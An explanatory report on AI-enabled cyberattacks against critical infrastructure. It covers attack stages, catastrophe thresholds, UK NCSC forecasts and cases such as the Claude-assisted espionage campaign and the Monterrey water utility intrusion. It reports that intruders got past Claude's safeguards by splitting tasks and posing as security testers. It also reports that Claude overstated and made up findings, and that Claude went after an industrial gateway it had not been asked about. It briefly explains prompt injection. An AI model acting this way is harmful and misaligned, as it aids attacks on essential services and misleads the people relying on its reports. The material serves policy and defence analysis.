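# AI-Enabled Attacks on Critical Infrastructure as a Possible First AI Catastrophe: What Security Agencies and Researchers Say

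## What would an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure involve, and when would it be a catastrophe?

Critical infrastructure means the systems that essential services depend on, such as power, water, health care, transport and finance. An AI-enabled attack on it is a cyberattack in which AI does any part of the work. During 2025 and 2026, the heads of AI companies, former American security officials and some researchers said such an attack could be the first large disaster caused with the help of AI. Their case rests on three claims that are easily confused but need separate evidence: AI makes attackers more capable, attackers who use AI can reach the machines that run a power station or a waterworks, and reaching those machines leads to mass harm.

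Governments judge whether infrastructure is critical by what would happen if it were lost. Britain has designated 13 sectors as critical national infrastructure. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, an asset qualifies if its loss would significantly reduce essential services, harm the economy or society, or weaken national security. The harm can be undramatic. After a cyberattack on a National Health Service supplier in June 2024, hospitals postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective procedures.

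### Office computers and plant computers

A utility runs two kinds of computer system. Its office IT handles email, billing and customer records, while its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work in OT. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads a sensor and follows a stored program to switch a pump, valve or breaker. Staff in a control room supervise many PLCs at once.

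An attack on OT can have a physical effect, such as a blackout, lost water pressure or damaged equipment. Wiping a billing server delays the bills, whereas changing the instructions in a PLC may burn out a pump.

OT is also old and often specific to its site. Operators delay repairs because a repair can mean stopping the plant. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, spoke of four or five decades of accumulated "technical debt", the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS reported in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). Some equipment is so rare that there might be just 12 of a given system in the world, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. That rarity has made OT hard to defend, since no vendor builds a product for 12 customers, but it has also deterred attackers.

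### Four stages of an attack

An attacker who wants a physical effect has to break into the office network, cross to the control network, learn how the plant works, and then cause harm despite safety systems and staff who can take manual control.

Attackers usually get in through the office network, because it is the part that faces the internet. They trick an employee into giving up a password, or they exploit a known vulnerability, a published flaw that has a fix the utility has not yet applied. AI can write the deceptive messages, sort through exposed devices, and study a vendor's patch for clues to the flaw it repairs. Doc McConnell, a former branch chief at America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Alspach that the gain from AI is in the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks", and that much of what his field has seen in OT required nothing novel.

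Moving from the office network to the control network is harder at a well-run utility, which separates the two and lets only a few machines communicate with both. The intruder has to find one of those machines, a painstaking search of a kind that software agents can do quickly. In January 2026, an intruder already inside the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Anthropic's Claude model to identify an industrial gateway. Intruders were getting faster in any case. In 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to move from their point of entry to other internal systems, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). That average covers intrusions in general, with or without AI, and is a poor guide to how long it takes to reach a control network.

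Some utilities don't separate their control equipment from the internet. Most of the American water systems that attackers struck in the summer of 2026 were small, and their PLCs were connected directly to the internet with default or weak passwords. CBINEWS noted that there was no evidence the attackers used AI.

An intruder who gains access to a controller sees settings and labels that make sense to the plant's own engineers, and still has to work out which changes would do damage and which would only set off an alarm. For years this difficulty kept most criminals away. Specialists expect AI to give attackers the greatest uplift at this stage, meaning the greatest gain in capability over what they could do without it. Wieczorek argues that studying a system that exists in only one town used to be a poor investment because the knowledge was useless anywhere else, but that it now takes "$3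 and three minutes" with a language model. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that groups a tier below the leading states would gain tools that only those states used to have.

Most of these specialists work for companies that sell security, and they offered judgements rather than measurements. A model has less documentation to draw on for a machine of which only 12 exist than for a common one, so its description of an obscure plant may be wrong in ways a novice would not notice.

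To cause physical harm, an attacker must then defeat two kinds of protection or act before they can respond. Protective equipment shuts down a turbine or closes a valve when speed, pressure or temperature passes a set limit, and staff can often run a process by hand until the computers are clean. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, warns in *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* that operators have only minutes to decide and that an overloaded generator can take weeks to replace. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI predicted in the summer of 2026 that attackers would use AI to disable safety systems outright. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI would let attackers strike the backup systems along with the main ones.

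These are predictions, and the obstacle to a very large attack may be coordination more than technical difficulty. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the research organisation GovAI examined whether attackers could cause a huge blackout by damaging critical grid equipment, or by triggering a cascade of failures and then keeping the power off. Neither route had a single narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers seemed to be limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. AI agents might one day do some of that work, but help with attacking a single plant would not be enough.

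Smaller-scale harm might not require intent. General Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, described a scenario to Axios in which a group with second-rate AI loses control of its agents, which then attack something poorly protected, such as a water or food supply.

### What attackers achieved without AI

Well-known attacks from before capable AI agents existed give a sense of scale. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about which events might change AI policy, describes attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In 2015 attackers compromised the information systems of three Ukrainian energy distribution companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2016 attackers briefly took a substation outside Kyiv offline, though they had intended longer-lasting damage.

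Colonial Pipeline supplies gasoline and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. In 2021, criminals held its billing systems to ransom but never touched the pipeline's controls. The company itself suspended operations. Fuel ran short across the region, drivers queued and bought in panic, and the White House became involved. The attackers received a ransom of $4.4 million.

The attack that reached only office systems disrupted public life more than the two that cut power. An AI-enabled attack could therefore cause a national crisis without reaching the later stages, if it led the owner of important infrastructure to shut it down. The Ukrainian cases, however, are evidence against forecasts of mass harm, because capable attackers reached the grid and power was still restored within hours.

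### Where the line for a catastrophe lies

"Catastrophe" has no agreed meaning in this debate, and the definitions in use differ enormously in scale. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts incidents into six categories. The most serious, Category 1 or "national cyber emergency", covers an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, and that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Category 2 covers an attack that has a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population.

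The 2017 WannaCry attack shut several hospitals for prolonged periods but still ranked only as Category 2 because, according to the security firm IRM (2018), no one died.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. An early version analysed by California State Assembly staff set it at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

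The incident must also involve a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the model must have materially contributed to the harm. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In an AI-orchestrated attack, agents carry out most of the steps while people choose the targets and approve the key decisions. Such an attack could kill hundreds and arguably fall outside this clause, depending on how a court interpreted "meaningful". An attack using a model below the computing threshold would not meet the definition.

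Surveys of experts have also used different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, whose results Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), used more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and also allowed for intangible harm to civilisation. The table compares the past attacks only by their harm, regardless of AI involvement, and the placings are a judgement based on the published definitions.

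| Yardstick | Harm to people | Economic harm | Ukraine, 2015 | Colonial, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC Category 1 | Any loss of life | "Severe", no figure | Probably Category 2: hours, not sustained | Arguable: severe disruption, no deaths |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | Far below | Below: no physical damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | Far below | Below |
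| MIT and Queensland survey | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Far below | Below |

The Kyiv attack of 2016 was briefer still and falls short of every line.

GovAI estimates that a grid attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for a week, or some 17 billion person-hours, to cause $100 billion of damage. If "a few hours" in Ukraine means three to six, the 2015 attack caused 0.7 to 1.4 million person-hours without power. The $100 billion attack would therefore be roughly 12,000 to 24,000 times as large, which agrees with GovAI's own figure of four orders of magnitude. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier. Much of the disagreement over whether a catastrophe is near is about which of these thresholds should count as one.

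### Who expects a cyberattack to come first

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that one of his company's models had already shown a potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Biological risks "may soon follow", he wrote, with serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not far behind. Sam Altman of OpenAI named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats. Asked in April 2026 about a world-shaking cyberattack within the year, he told Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Axios AM*, that it was "totally possible". His interviewers added that Altman has every reason to hype the technology. The same caution applies to the more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that warned in an open letter that August that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic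 issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

Others with less commercial interest have reached similar views. Small Wars Journal (2026) called a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack "arguably the most pressing threat today", because it could hit critical weaknesses precisely and on a massive scale. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argued that autonomous cyberweapons create a credible path to catastrophe, a weaker claim than Small Wars Journal's.

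The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 comes closest to testing the idea on a wider group. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event above the survey's threshold by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Because those errors are accidents, the result is stronger evidence that such an event would involve infrastructure than that attackers would cause it.

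An attack on infrastructure could be the first AI catastrophe without being the worst. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that biology was by far his greatest worry, because he thought cyberattacks were "much less likely to kill people" and saw some hope that defenders could keep up. Almost all the AI leaders Axios interviewed for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said privately that they feared a pathogen most.

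Former security officials tend to expect a serious but limited attack. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked six of them and Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, about such an attack. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain and called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured" within perhaps one year or five. Mandia expected a few targets or a single industry to suffer, because it makes no sense for an attacker to use its best tools on everything at once. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, worried most about hospitals, which criminals already attack with ransomware.

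In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective, which could increase the frequency and intensity of threats. This forecast covers cyberattacks in general and does not compare them with pandemics or other dangers from AI. The NCSC does not rank an infrastructure attack as the first AI disaster to expect, but its officials do call a grave attack likely. In 2018, years before AI agents could take part in such an attack, IRM quoted Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, as saying that a Category 1 attack was a matter of "when, not if". TechRound reported that after attackers targeted a Polish heat and power plant just after Christmas 2025, Jonathon Ellison, the NCSC's director for national resilience, wrote that disruption of everyday services "may sound far-fetched, but we know it's not".

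Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division said in the summer of 2026 that his team was seriously worried about attacks with physical consequences for water plants and power grids. But former CISA director Jen Easterly told Axios that the long-awaited AI attack would more likely be "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics".

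## What have the cybersecurity agencies forecast?

Since January 2024, the NCSC has published forecasts close to Easterly's "quiet evolution." Its analysts expect attackers to use AI mainly to carry out familiar attacks faster and against more victims. They have also grown more worried about infrastructure, and in November 2026 they called it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. "Highly likely" has an official numerical meaning, which most headlines leave out.

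### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express probability with seven standard phrases. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) matches each phrase to a range of probabilities. Officials prefer words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows.

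| Phrase | Probability | An NCSC judgement about AI that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 (May 2025) |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | None in the 2024 and 2025 assessments |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (May 2025) |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag (May 2025) |
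| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Criminals' use of AI to break in adds to the global ransomware threat (January 2024) |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 (November 2026) |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years (January 2024) |

The phrase most open to misreading is "realistic possibility", which means slightly worse than even odds but sounds like a polite way to say that something can't be ruled out. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski compared the numbers that quiz takers gave to such phrases, and the answers varied most for this one.

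Analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating reflects how sound the evidence is and how easily the judgement could change, for instance because events are moving quickly. The NCSC attached no such ratings to its 2024 and 2025 assessments of AI, so readers cannot tell how confident it was when it put the likelihood of one outcome at 40 to 50%.

### January 2024: help with phishing, little help inside the network

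In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC estimated how much uplift AI would give three groups of attackers over the following two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone is a higher rating than "moderate".

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
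|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Building malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices stood to gain most, chiefly because AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that give away a fraudulent email. But they would improve "from a low base", so they could gain a great deal and still be far less capable than a state. AI would also help all three groups by quickly summarising stolen data and identifying what is valuable.

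The smallest gains were in moving through a network, the step that takes an intruder from the office computers towards the plant. The NCSC's 2024 table does not rate the later stages of learning how a plant works and causing a physical effect, and the assessment never mentions critical infrastructure. Wieczorek and other specialists expect AI to help attackers most in studying unfamiliar industrial equipment, which the table neither supports nor contradicts.

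The table gives a probability for the most capable states' tools and an amount in the other cells. The NCSC thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if someone trained it on good examples of working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It saw a realistic possibility that a few states had large enough collections of exploits to do this. Everyone else would depend on human experts to write malware and find new flaws, at least in the near term. The threat to 2025 would therefore come from improvements to existing methods, though the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would go on to sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

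The NCSC's forecasts assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years, meaning AI that transforms society, such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could significantly affect malware and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. The table's low ratings for tools were therefore the most likely to go out of date.

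### May 2025: software flaws and a growing divide

In 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to matter most in deceiving people. Sixteen months later, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. It also dropped its assumption of no breakthrough and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a better than even chance.

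The best-known judgement in the NCSC's 2025 assessment is that there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lag or stay as they are. This forecast is about vulnerability, so it could prove correct without any attack. The NCSC based it on skilled attackers' ability to adapt AI models or build their own to find zero-days.

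A less quoted NCSC judgement gives infrastructure operators more reason to worry. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. It judged it highly likely that this would increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, "particularly any operational technology with lower levels of security". "Highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%, about twice that of the better-known judgement. Attackers need only a published flaw, not a secret one, and a plant that hasn't installed the fix. Since operators of industrial systems often postpone fixes, this is the more convincing account of how better AI could lead to attacks on industrial controls.

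The NCSC also expected AI to help defenders, but unequally. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. It therefore concluded that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. A small water company with no security staff would presumably fall behind.

The NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks, with no person involved from start to finish, were "unlikely" to 2027, meaning a 25 to 35% chance. It expected skilled attackers to stay involved while automating parts of the work, such as finding flaws and altering malware to avoid detection. An AI-orchestrated attack would be consistent with this forecast, because people still direct it.

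The assessment also covered a danger outside the scope of the 2024 one. Companies were connecting AI to their data and operational technology, which gives intruders another way in. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model may then follow them using whatever access its owner has given it.

### June 2026: three-quarters of incidents linked to states

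On 17 June 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave the annual security lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He said that over the previous year the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents at operators of critical infrastructure or in their "supporting ecosystem", and had attributed about 75% of them to states. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) gives the period as June 2025 to May 2026.

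Those incidents include attacks on suppliers as well as operators, and Horne's figures do not show how many involved AI. His main concern was what intruders might do later. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), he warned that adversaries were "prepositioning", or gaining hidden access now to cause mass disruption during a conflict. His clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure that investigators have linked to the Chinese state.

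Prepositioning complicates any forecast based on past harm. A state with access to a power company's networks may leave it unused for years, more because of a political decision than a lack of skill. AI could help such a state get into more infrastructure networks without causing any blackouts in peacetime.

Horne also presented a new forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical infrastructure. The Record quotes the NCSC's judgement as "highly likely", which means 80 to 90% on the yardstick. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) paraphrases it as "likely", which means 55 to 75%, and adds that the exploitation would be "at scale". The Record's version is probably the official one because it is a direct quotation.

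### November 2026: the ransomware forecast

The NCSC published its Annual Review on 3 November 2026, covering the twelve months to the end of August. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) says the agency's incident team received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support, and rated 80 as nationally significant. Earlier in the year Horne spoke of four nationally significant incidents a week, which would be about 200 a year. He may have been describing an earlier or busier period, but the gap is a reason not to infer a trend from these counts.

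Most successful attacks used familiar methods. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, sending phishing messages, misusing a genuine account, or exploiting a remote-access service. In his speech, Horne said the coming danger would arise "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed "tech on the cheap", meaning obsolete systems that organisations keep running for one more year and upgrades they put off to save money.

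Most of the evidence that AI has already changed the situation comes from the discovery of flaws. Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These patches help only organisations that install them promptly. But the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

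A case from the week before the Review is some evidence against the NCSC's view that AI is more likely to scale up existing techniques than to find brand new vulnerabilities. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the AI-assisted discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws could in theory let an attacker control a web server without a password. The NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations. An attacker would still use such a flaw for a familiar purpose, to break in through an internet-facing system.

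The Review's most quoted forecast is that AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) names power stations, airports and hospitals as possible targets.

A single attack by criminals in any of Britain's 13 critical sectors would be enough to fulfil the forecast. They could lock a hospital's booking system without affecting any physical equipment, and the attack would count even if it could have succeeded without AI. A repeat of the June 2024 attack on a National Health Service supplier, this time with AI-powered malware, would probably qualify.

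How bold the forecast is also depends on what "AI-powered" means. If it includes code that a model wrote in advance, the forecast is very easy to fulfil, because the NCSC was almost certain in May 2025 that attackers already used AI to generate basic malware. If it means malware that queries a model while it runs and adapts to what it finds, the forecast is bolder.

On either reading, the NCSC expects criminals to use AI against the organisations that run essential services. It does not estimate how likely they are to reach industrial controls or cause deaths. The June forecast about ageing technology is more relevant to industrial controls, because so much OT is old, but it does not predict a physical effect either.

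The publicity left out the probability. "Highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20% chance that no such attack will occur, but the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the press release for the Review, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Straits Times went further with its headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

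In the Review, the NCSC says it is highly likely that China, Russia and others will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by 2028. Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was highly likely to increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their basic goals. On that view, AI is unlikely to make a state want to black out British cities in peacetime if it did not already want to.

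The Review gives the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's FSB security service, as its example of an attempt to cause serious physical harm. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power in winter, about twice as many as in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Accounts of the Review don't mention any use of AI in the Polish attack. Horne also pointed to attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, which he said showed how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure.

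### Britain's defence programmes

The British government had announced new money for cyber defence on 24 October, ten days before the Review, and Horne welcomed it at the launch. Poireault lists these sums:

- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.
- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
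- £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, including a £25 million fund for British companies.
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots.
- £24 million to strengthen public-sector defences with AI.

Together they come to £314 million. The Review cites research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, so the new money equals about 2% of the annual cost.

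The NERV Centre builds on work inside government. Martin describes Project DROMOS, a trial in which officials used frontier AI to search the government's own networks for weaknesses. They planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where they found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. Under Cyber Shield, the NCSC will supply a platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents that work inside organisations across the country. The first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

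These programmes address the divide that the NCSC predicted in 2025, but operators must still fix the flaws that are found. The owner of an old pump controller has to stop the pump to install a patch, if the manufacturer supplies one. Smaller organisations also get only modest financial help. At the launch, ministers offered them a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security, which cuts the price to between £80 and £125 plus tax. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to passing Parliament in June, may matter more because it would compel operators of essential services to improve. The government also plans to consult on whether to make technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", but only with investment and clear direction.

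### The Five Eyes alert and American guidance

Five days after Horne's lecture, he and the heads of the other cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Journalists have often quoted one line from it: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories included the acting director of CISA and the head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency.

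The line refers to the arrival of frontier models that will transform both attack and defence, not to the timing of a disaster. The agencies gave no probabilities and did not discuss critical infrastructure as such. Their closest reference to it was a warning that slow patching increases risk "especially for operational systems with long update cycles".

The agencies wrote the statement to persuade company boards, which makes it weaker evidence than the NCSC's assessments. It predicts no specific event that a reader could later check. It recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach, actions that the agencies said "are not new". Since they still recommend the usual precautions, the agencies presumably expect more attacks of a kind they already understand.

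In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security and CISA published guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure that cover a wider range of dangers. The agencies sorted the risks into three groups: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design of AI. The guidelines are a framework for managing risk, not a forecast of which group will cause the most harm. CISA also warns about particular equipment, as it did in an August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers.

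In its October 2024 report *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly considered both AI-enabled attacks and the weaknesses that operators might introduce by adopting AI.

These bodies emphasise different risks partly because they have different jobs. The NCSC tracks hostile groups, and it worries most about neglected technology, which those groups can now search for flaws on a large scale. It considers China the state best placed to exploit those flaws. The Five Eyes agencies were addressing executives, and their main fear is that organisations will move too slowly. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA and CSET also had to advise operators who were installing AI, so they focused more on what could go wrong with the operators' own systems.

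A design failure could cause a blackout without any attacker, for example if an AI system that helps to balance a power grid misreads an unusual situation. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey includes such accidents, but the NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments cover only cyber intrusion.

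## What have attackers done with AI so far?

By late 2026, AI agents had carried out much of the work in several break-ins at governments and companies, and attackers had used AI-written scripts to get into industrial controllers. None of the main published cases shows AI contributing to a physical effect. Attackers disturbed physical equipment at American water utilities in the summer of 2026, but no one has shown that they used AI to do it.

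The table shows how far each case got through the four stages of an attack, from the office network to physical harm.

| Case | AI's part | People's part | Furthest point reached | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Most of the hands-on work | Chose targets, approved key steps | Office networks | Stolen data |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Wrote and ran the tools, spotted the industrial gateway | Broke in, set the task | Failed to cross to the control network | Stolen data |
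| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Agents ran 12 waves of attacks | Built the system of agents | Office networks | Stolen passwords and personnel records |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote the scripts | Looked for exposed devices | Inside controllers, studying them | None reported |
| American water utilities, from July 2026 | None known | Changed controller settings | Physical effect | Flooding, lost pressure |
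| British power plant, July 2026 | None known | Not public | Not public | Four days offline |

### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using Claude Code, its AI programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The intruders targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

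The group's operators chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

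Claude needed human approval to move from scouting to breaking in, to use stolen passwords to get deeper into the target's systems, and to finalize which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work overall.

In that work, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

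Security researchers including Dan Tentler and Kevin Beaumont doubted Anthropic's account. Critics said that it offered little technical evidence, that the attackers' tools were ordinary, and that the 90% figure was hard to believe.

The evidence is thin. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders or check the attribution to China. It inferred Claude's autonomy partly from the pace of activity, which peaked at several operations per second, but ordinary scanning programs also work faster than people. The timings in its two worked examples imply that people accounted for roughly 1 to 14% of the time, while Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. Both could be true if the operators spent longer setting up the campaign. Still, Anthropic's figure of 80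 to 90% for Claude's share looks like a rough estimate.

Anthropic agrees with its critics that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day. The group's own programming went into connecting these programs to Claude. Anthropic finds this more worrying, because less skilled groups could copy a method that needs only ordinary tools.

The operation was espionage, and Anthropic describes no sabotage or attempt to reach industrial controls. In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would barely help attackers move through a network. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude was doing that work 20 months later, which contradicts the forecast.

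### The water utility in Monterrey

The evidence from Mexico is better, because outsiders could examine what the intruder left behind. In late February 2026, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from a campaign that had compromised several Mexican government organisations since December. It asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of those files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

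The unidentified intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather intelligence there. Claude wrote, tested and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and organised it in Spanish. Claude's main program, which it named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", was 17,000 lines long and used only publicly known techniques. Claude mainly saved the intruder time, by repairing or replacing whatever failed and doing in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

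During this search Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a system that passes data between a utility's office computers and its plant and lets staff monitor and control equipment. The intruder had not asked Claude to look for one and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack. The attack failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder later entered the control network by another route.

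A single password therefore stopped the attack at the second stage. If Claude had guessed it, the intruder would still have had to learn how the plant worked before damaging it deliberately. Even so, an AI model pointed a data thief towards a plant in Monterrey, whereas much of the discussion of AI and infrastructure assumes an attacker who already wants to harm one.

Dragos has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it found that current models give them no new capability specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells security for industrial networks and would profit from more alarm, so these cautious findings are credible. Its advice that operators need monitoring as well as firewalls and patches is reasonable, though Dragos has a commercial interest in it because it sells monitoring.

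The Monterrey case is also relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's espionage report. Two outside companies examined recovered files and found that Claude had done much of the technical work in a real intrusion. That makes it hard to argue that a model could not have played such a role in the espionage campaign, though it doesn't confirm the report's figure of 80 to 90%.

### Taiwan and the seven energy companies

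In August 2026 several outlets reported, based on a blog post by the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream, that AI agents had attacked energy companies in Asia the month before. CBINEWS reported that the agents broke into at least seven of these companies, but it is doubtful that they broke into any. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, which cites Dream's post directly, describes only reconnaissance of the energy companies and a nuclear safety agency. Al-Monitor (2026) also reported that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities. The Financial Times, as quoted in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, wrote more vaguely that the attackers "expanded their operations" to these targets.

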